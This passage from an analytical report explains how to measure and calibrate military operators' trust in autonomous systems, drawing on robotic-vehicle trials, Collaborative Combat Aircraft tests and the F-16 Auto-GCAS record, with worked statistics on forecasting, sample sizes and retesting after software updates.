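The chance of winning is the measure most directly relevant to trust, but it is hard to calculate. An assessor needs a record of similar fights, but speed, height, angle and distance can combine in so many ways that few earlier fights match closely. A looser definition of "similar" includes more fights, but less relevant ones. The software could instead assess itself, though it may misjudge its own weaknesses. Taylor thinks the solution probably has to combine both methods. Agents from different developers also don't supply equivalent data, so an assessor built for one may not work for another.

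Checking the estimate also takes a lot of work. To confirm a displayed figure of 75% to within about 10 percentage points, a team would need results from about 72 independent fights in which the display showed 75%. It would need more fights for every other figure, and a new set after a major software change.

The software may also update its estimate several times a second, faster than a pilot can follow. Averaging the figure over the last 3 seconds would steady it, but the information would then be about 1.5 seconds old on average. An aircraft at 500 miles per hour covers 1,100 feet in that time.

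More information doesn't necessarily help. In Vogl and colleagues' experiment, displays that explained what the automation was doing and why increased the aviators' workload and did not significantly raise their trust. The aviators also understood the situation better without the explanations. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing such information on request or only in certain phases. The SoarTech pilots similarly wanted the situation cue only when they were on the defensive. Cues can also spoil a gaze measurement, because pilots who always have the display in front of their eyes can check on the software without looking up.

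### Comparing trust with the system's record

Many studies treat an increase in trust as an improvement. After the Iowa pilot explained why he had paddled off, the graduate student told him the team would need to push his behaviour in the opposite direction. This would be right if the software deserved more trust than he gave it, but otherwise the team would be training him to ignore a justified doubt. Taylor notes that calibration sometimes means telling people to trust the system less. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes comparing pilots' trust with the software's capability as the next step after measuring and modelling that trust.

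A simple way to make the comparison is to ask operators before each run to forecast the probability that the system will succeed. Everyone should first agree on what counts as success. After the run, the team subtracts the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the forecast and squares the difference. The average of these squares over all the runs is the mean squared error, also called the Brier score, and lower is better.

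Suppose an operator forecasts 90% for each of ten landings, and seven succeed. Each success adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each failure adds 0.9² = 0.81:

(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25

A forecast of 70% every time would have scored 0.21. Now suppose five of the landings were in light winds, where all succeeded, and five were in strong crosswinds, where two did. The table adds two more operators:

| Forecast | Average forecast minus success rate | Mean squared error |
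|---|---|---|
| 90% for every landing | +20 points | 0.25 |
| 50% for every landing | −20 points | 0.25 |
| 70% for every landing | 0 | 0.21 |
| 95% in light winds, 45% in crosswinds | 0 | 0.12 |

The first two operators have the same score, although one expects too much and the other too little, so the team should always report the average difference as well. The last operator does best by recognising which landings are risky. Lee and See call this ability resolution, and an average trust rating would not show it at all.

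Squaring the errors also gives operators a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance is 70% gets the best expected score by saying 70%. If the team averaged the absolute errors instead, the same person would do best by saying 100%.

Ten runs are too few to judge an operator's forecasts. A system with a true success rate of 90% will succeed seven or fewer times in ten runs about 7% of the time, so the operator who forecast 90% may have been right but unlucky. If testers have a longer record for the same software and conditions, the team should compare the forecasts with that record. Scores from different sets of runs aren't directly comparable, because some runs are harder to predict. Operators should also forecast how likely they are to succeed when doing the task by hand, for use in the three-probability test.

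### A minimum set of measures

A programme without a human-factors laboratory can still collect most of what it needs:

| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before the trial | Each operator's forecast for the system and for themselves, separately for each condition; a baseline score on any second task |
| Before each run | A forecast for that run, with safety and task success as separate questions |
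| During the run | Every takeover and every action by a protective system, with times; the second-task score; how long operators took to notice planted faults |
| Straight after the run | The reason for each takeover, with a replay to help the operator remember; what the operator would have done differently |
| After the trial | The original forecasts again, and an open question about what the system does badly |
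| From the testers | The system's success rate in each condition, the software version, and who or what was moving the controls |

Eye tracking is the first thing to add if the operator has other work and the team can tell from the recording what the operator was checking. Ratings during a run are worth adding for long, slow tasks, where an operator can answer without losing track of the machine. Bodily signals should usually come last because they need specialists, reliable equipment and matching manoeuvres flown by a human, and even then they mostly show how hard the operator is working.

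The measures will sometimes conflict. An operator might forecast 95%, never take over, and still check the aircraft every two seconds. She may be less sure than she claims, or she may check that often because her training requires it. The team should ask her which before combining the measures into a single trust score, because the score would hide the conflict.

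## Running trials with the crews who will use the system

Many participants in trust studies using real aircraft were test pilots or test pilot students, and an ordinary squadron has few of either. A programme has to let its future crews operate the system themselves, with their own training and usual workload, to find out whether they will rely on it sensibly.

### Why test crews are a poor guide

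A test pilot often knows which software version is flying, has helped plan the manoeuvre, and can ask an engineer about anything odd. Search, the test pilot whose instinct was to stop when a machine surprised him, writes in War on the Rocks about the first live flight of the control software in a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside its fighters. A specialist was always on call during the flight, and Search warns that combat missions won't have such controlled conditions.

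Ordinary crews may trust the system more than test crews do, or less. A test pilot who has seen dozens of faults may be warier than a new crew that has seen none, or more confident because he watched engineers fix them.

The system can also perform worse when ordinary crews use it. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft succeeds 95% of the time when it receives the right instruction and always fails when it receives the wrong one. Test pilots who give the right instruction 99% of the time will succeed on about 94% of tasks, while busy squadron pilots who give it 85% of the time will succeed on about 81%. Squadron pilots who expect the test pilots' results will overestimate how well the system will work for them.

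### Robotic gunnery at Fort Carson

In 2020 the US Army had a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, try out weaponized robotic combat vehicles in live-fire gunnery. Soldiers commanded the robots from inside modified armoured vehicles. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that four soldiers trained to crew the armoured vehicles and eight to operate the robots or fire their weapons. All of them practised in simulation before practising on the real vehicles.

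Trained evaluators scored each engagement out of 100, mainly on how quickly the crew dealt with its targets, and 70 was enough to qualify. Three of the four robotic vehicle crews qualified in 20 of their combined 21 engagements. The fourth, the least experienced, qualified in only 3 of 7 because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

The soldiers' trust was much less impressive than their shooting. They rated the camera systems that showed them their surroundings, and the robotic vehicle crews also rated the robots:

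| Role | Trust in the camera systems (0 to 100) | Robot is trustworthy (1 to 7) | Robot's autonomous capability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicle operators | 52 | – | – |
| Armoured vehicle gunners | 43 | – | – |
| Robotic vehicle operators | 26 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Robotic vehicle gunners | 51 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Every average rating of the robots was below the neutral score of 4. Soldiers in the same role disagreed widely about the cameras, with standard deviations of 32 to 37 points, so the differences between roles could easily be due to chance in such a small group. But the low ratings are consistent with the soldiers' behavior. They did many tasks manually and were slow to adopt the new technology, despite substantial training.

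The gunners considered the robots' autonomous driving a problem, although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners' opinions. A trial should therefore collect each person's ratings before the crew discusses the run, or one sceptical operator's opinion could show up in several people's ratings.

Brewer and colleagues also analysed what crews said during four of the runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", usually made up 6% to 8% of the conversation, but only about 4% in the run with the lowest score. The researchers suggest that such words could indicate how well a team is working and perhaps how much it trusts the system. The link to trust is speculative, because they analysed only four runs and a crew that finds more targets has more to say about seeing them, whether or not it trusts the robot.

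### Was the technology too new?

One possible reason for the soldiers' reluctance, according to Brewer and colleagues, is that the technology was at an early stage of development and completely new to its users. These two explanations call for different remedies. More practice should have helped if the robots worked well but felt unfamiliar, but if they worked badly, the engineers needed to improve them.

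The soldiers' comments support the first explanation. In reviews after the exercises, they raised concerns about safety and reliability. The displays had technical faults, and the systems may not have made clear what had gone wrong when they failed. The soldiers' training also makes unfamiliarity a somewhat less likely explanation, although practising on a machine that keeps failing would itself lead people to avoid it.

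Safety rules also limited the robots' speed in autonomous mode, so soldiers in a timed exercise had a reason to drive by hand whatever they thought of the autonomy.

The gunnery scores can't show whether the soldiers undertrusted the robots. They reflect the skill of crews who did much of the work themselves, and Brewer and colleagues don't report how often the autonomous functions succeeded or how the same soldiers performed with and without them. I suspect the soldiers mostly did not undertrust the robots, but a follow-up could test this. One group would keep using the same software for several weeks, and a group of newcomers would start on an improved version. If trust rose in the first group while the robot performed no better, unfamiliarity was part of the problem. If the newcomers' first ratings were well above what the original soldiers' had been, the immature technology probably was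 too.

### Following soldiers through live exercises

A later Army project tracked trust through a series of increasingly realistic events. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, reports data from 114 soldiers at six of these events, from a table-top war game to live fire with armed drones and a four-legged robot carrying a gun.

The most useful model for a planner is a three-week exercise in which soldiers fought mock battles by day and night. Eleven members of one platoon learned to use an armed drone and then took it on missions. They filled in trust questionnaires before training, after training, after the platoon's missions and again after larger missions with the whole company. This schedule lets researchers separate the effect of training from the effect of using the drone, which Walker and colleagues could not do with their 20-minute drives.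 Researchers also stayed with the soldiers for a month and used cameras on the operators' uniforms to record them planning, fighting and reviewing their missions.

The team then built a virtual version with the same terrain, controllers and systems, and added mistakes that operators and machines had made in the earlier exercises. In the virtual version, every soldier can encounter an error that a live platoon might encounter only once. Comparing trust in the two settings would work best if the same soldiers took part in both.

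Equipment failures disrupted the live-fire event. The drone crews had to stop when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, so only four of its six soldiers could complete a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues regard the broken drones as an important data point on trust. That seems better than discarding the day and repeating it, since the soldiers had just learned how sturdy the drones were. The three drone groups had also experienced different levels of success, so their ratings could show whether trust followed performance.

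The team was still analysing its data in 2025, so those ratings are not available yet. The questionnaire may also need replacing. It asked soldiers to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire. When the researchers grouped the questions by which answers varied together, one of the four groups made little sense. Some questions were also confusing or asked two things at once. The researchers concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust. So far the project is a good example of how to follow soldiers through real exercises, but it doesn't show that the exercises improved their calibration.

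### Operators who have flown crewed aircraft

Operators' backgrounds can also affect their trust ratings. In *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 drone operators online. Those with at least 100 hours of crewed flying rated drone systems as significantly less trustworthy than those with fewer hours. The two groups did not differ detectably in their general tendency to trust automation.

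This suggests that the experienced pilots doubted drones in particular, though a survey of 38 people could have missed a modest difference in general attitudes. The pilots may notice bad handling that others miss, or they may judge a small drone by the safety standards of an airliner. The survey can't show which group was more accurate, because it recorded opinions of the systems, not their performance. It also can't show that flying experience caused the difference.

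Experienced pilots may also have good reason to rely on a drone less than newer operators do, even if everyone agrees about its abilities, because they may do the task better by hand. A trial that recruits only former fighter pilots could therefore poorly predict how much operators will rely on the drone in a unit that also trains people who have never flown.

### Setting up a crew trial

The trial should draw its crews from the units that will receive the system, including people who didn't volunteer. It should give them exactly the training the service intends to provide. If engineers are present, they should intervene only for safety, and someone should log every question they answer, because a crew that succeeds with help has not shown that it can succeed alone.

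Crews should do the whole job, from loading the mission plan to recovering the vehicle, while handling the radio calls and other tasks they will have in service. They should also do part of the job by hand for comparison. Whenever they choose manual control, they should say whether the reason was doubt, speed, habit or orders. Asking for the reason at Fort Carson would have helped to separate distrust from the effect of the speed limit.

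The number of crews matters as well as the number of runs. If a quarter of crews struggle with a system, a trial with four randomly chosen crews has a 32% chance of including none that struggle. With ten crews, the chance falls to 6%.

Runs by the same crew also tend to resemble one another. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per crew and ρ describes how alike a crew's runs are, from 0 (no more alike than runs by different crews) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.3, the 28 engagements at Fort Carson would provide only about as much information as 10 independent ones. The same 28 spread over 14 crews would be equivalent to about 22. Training 14 crews costs more, but a programme with only four should at least report each crew's results separately.

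### Collaborative Combat Aircraft in 2026

During 2026 the Air Force moved its CCAs from developers' flight tests towards their intended users. Its Experimental Operations Unit, which develops ways of using the aircraft, did much of this work. Military Times' *Air Force unit executes test of Anduril’s semiautonomous combat drone* describes how the unit's airmen operated Anduril's YFQ-44A in April. They used a rugged laptop to upload mission plans, start taxiing and take-off, and give the aircraft tasks in flight. An Anduril vice president said that a handful of maintainers with a couple of days of training could prepare it for another sortie.

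In July the unit ran a multi-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Airmen refuelled, loaded and relaunched the aircraft, and flew it alongside crewed ones, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* adds that the Air Force's operational test centre observed the exercise under a new process meant to supply data for fielding decisions earlier than usual. Of the year's events, this was the closest to the kind of trial described above, because the intended users ran it while separate testers collected data.

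In October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the cockpit, giving high-level instructions that the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). In November, several Collaborative Combat Aircraft flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics for fighting beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

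The next step was Emerald Flag, a large exercise in Florida. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported on 3 December that two YFQ-44As and two of General Atomics' YFQ-42s had left Creech to take part. The Air Force planned to fly them alongside several types of crewed fighter.

None of these accounts contains trust data:

| Event | What the published accounts establish | What a claim about trust would need |
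|---|---|---|
| April sorties | The unit's own airmen operated the aircraft | Their expectations before and after |
| July exercise | They did so outside a normal test setting, and testers collected data | Publication of any trust measures, with the aircraft's success rates |
| October flight | An F-22 pilot directed one drone | The number of instructions it carried out correctly, and when the pilot doubted it |
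| November formation | Several drones flew together | The operators' trust in each drone, and any takeovers |
| Emerald Flag | Four drones left for the exercise | Results, which were not yet public on 3 December |

The Air Force may hold better evidence than it has released. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, said before Emerald Flag that such small steps are where "you get the intangibles like trust in the CCA". He is probably right that crews need to fly with the drones. But trust can be recorded, and asking each pilot for a forecast before and after every sortie would take little effort.

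Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, wants crews to do much of their learning in simulators, where they can complete more trials. According to Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026), he said that in simulated battles, pilots with CCAs were soundly beating those without them and losing no crewed fighters. He also worried that the service would use early setbacks in exercises as an excuse to pull back. His concern is fair if the setback is a single bad day, but some setbacks are good reasons to slow down, and setting pass marks in advance makes those harder to dismiss.

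### One drone, then several

On 1 December Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned that the service could be "drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything. Trevithick (2026) notes in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that earlier proposals ranged from three to eight drones for each crewed fighter. The October flight had one drone, so it provides little evidence of how a pilot would manage a full group.

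Airforce Technology's *USAF F-16, F-15 pilots in human-machine teaming demo* describes an earlier event in which two fighter crews controlled two drones each. It suggests that such teams could reduce pilots' workload but gives no workload measurements. The controls can also add to that workload. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics vice president admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard. In a February test with a stand-in drone, the company replaced the tablet with software running on the F-22 and a new pilot interface.

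Too much work can also leave a pilot relying on drones she doesn't trust, because she has no time to check them. A trial could start with one drone and add another only while the crew still notices planted faults in time. If pilots catch 9 faults in 10 with two drones and 5 in 10 with four, the limit for that crew and interface is probably below four, even if they say they feel relaxed. Cropsey wants people to make their errors in virtual trials before anyone risks a life, and a simulator is well suited to finding this limit. Crews should then check it with a few real flights at and below the limit, because real flying adds physical strain and radio traffic.

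### When the drone does something unexpected

A crew can't ask an engineer about each of a drone's actions, so it needs a way to respond when an action surprises it. Pilots have traditionally assumed that a surprise means a malfunction. Search argues that this habit will waste much of what the new software offers, because developers built it to find workable solutions that an operator may not anticipate. He wants crews to expect surprises and judge them on their merits.

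His example is a patrol area that loses one corner. A human pilot would barely change the route, but the software might cut across instead of following the new boundary, because cutting across covers more ground. An operator who mistakes this for a fault would cancel a sensible decision.

Search proposes one manual for supervising such software on every aircraft that uses it. The manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may be quite different from how hard they are for a person, and express the risks as probabilities. It would also account for how much attention the operator has to spare. He rejects simply telling crews to "expect the unexpected" as too vague to help. The proposal is sensible, but its probabilities would need as much testing as any other success rate.

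Search's own test flight is a good argument for stopping. The software had to keep the aircraft at a set height and speed within an area on the map, but it made an inappropriate turn. Search ordered the aircraft onto a planned heading to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a mid-air collision. The test would have gained little from waiting to see whether the turn had merit.

Both positions can be right, depending on how likely a fault is and how serious each kind of mistake would be. Suppose the software makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are faulty. An experienced crew is surprised by 16 of the faulty decisions and by 49 (5%) of the 980 sound ones, so about 25% of its 65 surprises are faults. Most surprises are harmless, as Search expects, but a surprise still raises the probability of a fault from 2% to 25%. A newer crew that is surprised by the same 16 faults but by 20% of the sound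 decisions would have 212 surprises, and fewer than 8% of them would be faults. Its surprise is a weaker warning, which is one reason to give crews more time with the system before asking them to judge it.

If p is the probability that the surprising action is a fault, stopping it is the better choice when

p × (harm from letting a fault continue) > (1 − p) × (loss from stopping a sound action)

In a test flight near another aircraft, a fault could kill someone and a needless stop only means repeating the run, so the crew should stop the drone even if p is only 1%. Over an empty range with plenty of altitude, a fault may do so little harm that the crew can let the drone continue and watch it. In combat, stopping a sound manoeuvre could lose the drone or the pilot it was protecting, so the same 25% might justify letting it run. The crew can't work this out with a collision seconds away, so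 it needs simple limits set in advance, such as a minimum separation below which it always stops the drone. In cases the limits don't cover, it should be free to use its judgement.

Crews can practise that judgement with recordings or simulations of unexpected drone actions, some sound and some faulty, by choosing each time whether to stop the drone. Instructors should score both the share of faults the crew stops and the share of sound actions it leaves alone. Both scores are needed because a crew could catch every fault by always stopping the drone, or avoid interrupting any sound action by never stopping it, without exercising any judgement.

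## Keeping trust accurate after the system enters service

A crew whose trust in a system is accurate at the end of trials can lose that accuracy within a year, because engineers update the software, newcomers replace the people who attended the trials, and stories about the system spread between squadrons. Pilots' trust in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, is unusually well documented. Researchers interviewed the pilots who tested it, then questioned squadron pilots after it entered service in 2014.

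### How Auto-GCAS works

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high g-forces. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. An earlier aid recovered the aircraft only if the pilot pressed a button, which an unconscious pilot can't do.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the automatic system works:

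1. It locates the aircraft over a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the flight path.
3. It draws a profile of the nearby ground from the map.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

Deciding how long the system should wait before pulling up was difficult. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand at the limit of their comfort. Their anxiety ratings afterwards showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Pilots found an automatic recovery premature if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would just clear the ground. Those 1.5 seconds also have to allow for every error in the map, the sensors and the predicted recovery.

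This limit ruled out a system that only warns. Even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery, so a warning early enough to help would always seem too early to the pilot. The developers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

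### What test pilots said

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked that it recovers with a wings-level, 5-g pull-up, as they had been trained to do. Experiencing successful recoveries in testing helped them trust it too, as did two arrowheads on the head-up display that move together as a recovery approaches.

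In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues asked the test pilots to mark their trust on a graph against the system's capability. The 11 who did so tended to start with too little trust for the capability they perceived, and ended with trust that nearly matched it. They finished slightly on the cautious side, which the researchers call healthy scepticism. Because the pilots judged both trust and capability themselves, a pilot who greatly overrated the system could still have marked an exact match between the two.

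The interviews also revealed a risk of overtrust. Three of the 15 pilots said having Auto-GCAS would change the way they flew, and one said he was more comfortable flying lower with it. The arrowheads could encourage this by showing pilots how much closer to the ground they can go. Developmental test pilots generally wanted the arrowheads off by default, while operational test pilots wanted them on. Other pilots thought the system would benefit their colleagues but considered themselves too good to need it.

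### In the squadrons

Test pilots had helped develop the system, so squadron pilots might not have shared their approval. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (Richardson, Truong and colleagues, 2017) analysed a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, conducted shortly after the system entered service. It tested a standard model in which people accept a technology if they find it useful and easy to use, and concluded that a version adapted to Auto-GCAS was valid. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* reports that pilots who found the system easier to use also tended to find it more useful, but the relationship was only medium-sized, which is unsurprising for a system that normally needs no action from the pilot.

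About 12% of the surveyed pilots said they had experienced an activation. The other pilots had to base their opinions on training, the system's behaviour in ordinary flight and what they heard from others. The survey could show which attitudes were correlated, but not whether pilots' expectations of the system were accurate.

Researchers can use interviews to explore how those opinions form. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes the Air Force's plan for a four-year field study with visits to F-16 bases in several countries. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year, in which researchers asked pilots how their opinions had developed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard and whether the system had changed their flying. Pilots generally accepted Auto-GCAS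 but, like the test pilots, remained sceptical. The researchers judged the pilots' trust to be appropriate and found that lives saved had contributed to it. The interviews again suggested that the arrowheads could change how pilots fly.

Stories of saved pilots spread easily because they are short and have a clear outcome. The first reported save, in Syria, became public within months of the system's introduction. In January 2020, an F-16 pilot over Nevada passed out at 15,800 feet, and the software began its recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. The pilot woke during the pull-up and helped, but too late to have prevented a crash without the software, according to the Air Force Safety Center in Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*.

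Such a story is evidence that the system can recover the aircraft when the pilot can't. It is weak evidence of how often the system succeeds, because no pilot returns to describe a recovery that failed. Pilots in the first-year study also tended to blame faults on hardware. If they were right, they could reasonably keep trusting the software after a fault. If the software was to blame, attributing faults to hardware would leave them trusting the software too much, so maintainers should tell crews what they found.

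### What the record of saves can prove

The latest dated official count of aircraft saved by the automatic ground collision avoidance system is from April 2022. The U.S. Air Force then credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) describes continuing upgrades to the F-16 system but gives no new total.

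The number of saves depends on the definition of a save. In the 2016 F-22 event, the pilot responded to the system's warning and pulled up before the system took control. The Safety Center counts this as a save, but Lockheed Martin considers only the 2020 F-22 event a definite one. The Aviationist attributes the disagreement to differences in the available data and in software versions. A programme should keep such cases, but count successful warnings separately from successful takeovers.

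The developers designed Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98% of ground collisions like those in past records. Twelve saves are too few to confirm that figure. Even if the system had never failed when needed, 12 successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 22%. The 98% figure therefore rests mainly on engineering analysis and flight tests.

Accident totals are another source of evidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force lost six F-16s in fiscal 2015, five in 2016, two in each of the next two years and one in 2019. Programme officials cited Auto-GCAS as one of the measures behind the decline. But the Air Force had lost none in fiscal 2014, which ended in the month the system entered service, so the totals don't show a steady decline if that year is included. They also cover accidents the system can't prevent, such as mid-air collisions. Comparing ground collisions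 per flying hour in F-16s with and without the system would be a fairer test, although the two groups may have flown different missions.

### How far the case carries over to learned software

Auto-GCAS usually acts after the pilot has lost the ability to respond. In the three-probability test, an unconscious pilot's chance of recovering by hand (M) is close to zero, so a system that worked only half the time would still be much better, provided it did not intervene on flights where it wasn't needed. This helps explain why false alarms mattered so much to the test pilots. By contrast, software that flies a whole landing or dogfight replaces an alert person who may be good at it.

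The rest of the work of keeping trust accurate is also simpler for Auto-GCAS. It has one manoeuvre, which pilots already know. Engineers can usually work out afterwards whether the aircraft would have crashed. A learned agent may choose a new action many times a second, usually with no obvious right answer. Making the agent fly like a pilot would make it easier to predict, but could remove the unexpected solutions that Search aims to get crews to accept.

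Learned software that is used often has an advantage over Auto-GCAS, because operators can discover its weaknesses sooner if somebody records them. For example, an uncrewed aircraft that lands every day will make more landings in a month than Auto-GCAS made F-16 saves in over seven years.

Frequent updates can undo that advantage. Auto-GCAS took about three decades to develop, whereas TWZ's *AI is now helping the F-35 spot enemy air defenses* reports that engineers in a recent F-35 project reprogrammed AI software in minutes. The time needed to obtain the data and load the result onto an aircraft is unknown. If a squadron gets a new version every week, 500 good landings may include only 10 with the current one. Retraining can also change behaviour unintentionally, because it adjusts many of a neural network's values at once.

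Pilots' good opinion of Auto-GCAS is no reason to expect them to trust an AI wingman, but the methods used for Auto-GCAS still carry over to learned systems. Developers can measure in flight what operators will tolerate, and researchers can ask test crews and squadron crews the same questions.

### What to record

Each moment of possible danger has one of four outcomes:

| | System intervenes | System doesn't intervene |
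|---|---|---|
| Intervention was needed | Save, or a failed recovery | Miss |
| Intervention wasn't needed | False activation | Normal operation |

News reports mostly cover the saves. A squadron needs a record of all outcomes, along with flying hours, the software version and whether the system was on. For an agent that acts continuously, the squadron can continue the takeover log from the trials and add what would probably have happened without each takeover.

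Near misses need their own log entry because the operator may have prevented the accident. A log of automatic takeovers alone would omit the 2016 F-22 event. The software can detect many such cases by storing the smallest margin on each flight, such as the time left before a recovery would have begun. If those margins shrink across a squadron after a system arrives, pilots may be flying lower because they are relying on it. Lieutenant Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led F-35 testing, warned pilots against this in an Air Force Research Laboratory article, telling them to fly as if the system weren't there.

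The habit would be most dangerous where the system offers no protection. Suppose Auto-GCAS prevents 98% of ground collisions when it is running, but is off or unavailable for a tenth of flying hours. Out of 100 situations that would have ended in a crash without it, 10 still do because the system isn't running, and about 2 because it fails. If pilots take enough extra risk to double the number of such situations, crashes rise from about 12 to about 24. That is still far fewer than 100, but crashes while the system isn't running double from 10 to 20.

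Logs can't show why an operator hesitated or misunderstood a display, so a programme also needs reports from people. NASA runs a voluntary scheme for aviation in which reports are confidential and bring no punishment. Confidentiality matters because a pilot who nearly hit a hill may otherwise not report it. The scheme receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *CALLBACK*.

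However, the number of voluntary reports is a poor measure of risk. If a squadron's reports double after a safety briefing, the aircraft may have become worse or people may be more willing to report. ACSF (2026), which reviews reports from business aviation, says its data can show where risk is concentrated but can't yet show how much the risk has changed. Automatic logs are better for measuring how often problems occur.

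A programme should also decide in advance which rates will prompt an investigation. Suppose a system has averaged one false activation per 10,000 flying hours, and the first 10,000 hours after an update contain four. If the true rate hadn't changed, four or more would occur only about 2% of the time. That is enough reason to investigate, and to tell crews about the four activations before the investigation is finished.

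### Telling operators about failures

Rumours can spread when operators aren't kept informed. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS didn't work, based on the crash of an aircraft that didn't have it. Some pilots also believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with a different system. A short notice after each accident, stating whether the system was installed, switched on and needed, would correct both mistakes.

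A regular bulletin should report saves, misses, failed recoveries and false activations together. A system with 12 saves in 12 emergencies would produce as many success stories as one with 12 saves in 20, but pilots should expect much more from the first. The bulletin should also report each software version separately and list which failures engineers have fixed, which they can reproduce, and which they can't yet explain.

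The test pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it than when an engineer or manager did, so pilots are also good choices to deliver bad news. A pilot who presents only the system's saves will probably be persuasive too, which is a reason for the testers, rather than the pilot, to prepare the figures. Most of the experiments described earlier found that trust recovered quickly after a failure, which may reassure managers who worry that admitting one will destroy trust.

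Every few months, operators should also make the same forecasts as at the trials and compare them with the latest record. This is especially useful for newcomers, who never saw the trials and may know the system mainly from stories.

### Which changes need new physical runs

After the system succeeded on one version of the F-16, air forces tested it separately on the F-35 and on older F-16s with analogue flight controls. A source told Janes that the F-35 and F-16 systems were "inherently the same" apart from changes to fit the F-35's flight software, but testers still flew the F-35 version to check that it did no harm, caused no nuisance activations and worked with the aircraft's other computers. In April 2019, after those flights, the test wing recommended putting it into service, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

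After Auto-GCAS entered service, the squadron that first tested it on the F-16 tested fixes for problems found in the field, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

To decide which demonstrations to repeat, a programme can list each claim it has made to operators, along with the conditions and components that the evidence for that claim depended on. If any of these change, the evidence no longer supports the claim. If engineers can't tell whether a change affects a claim, they should assume it does.

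| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A fix to how the computer stores its logs | Ground tests, if engineers can show that it leaves timing and control alone |
| A new display or warning sound | Tests with operators, in a simulator first |
| A new sensor, heavier load or different flight controls | Physical runs of every function that uses them |
| A new aircraft type | Ground tests and a full set of physical runs |
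| A new mission, region or kind of weather | Physical runs in the conditions that are new |
| Retrained decision-making software | A fixed set of physical runs across all conditions, with extra runs where simulation shows changes |

A new mission can require new tests even if the vehicle stays the same. In February 2026, the Air Force Safety Center announced that the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme had entered a new phase of developmental testing to integrate weapons. Earlier flights in which a drone kept formation safely can't show that it releases a weapon safely.

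Operators need a new demonstration when a change affects what they should expect or do. If only the engineers' evidence is out of date, a written result may be enough for the crews.

### An update that cancels part of the evidence

Suppose an update to a fighter's flight-control software makes it roll more slowly when it carries heavy fuel tanks. From a steep bank, reaching wings-level now takes 0.6 seconds longer than its ground-avoidance system predicts. The 1.5-second limit below is the real one for Auto-GCAS, but the errors are invented:

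| Largest error, in seconds | Before the update | After the update | After engineers correct the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted recovery | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Terrain map | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sensors | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

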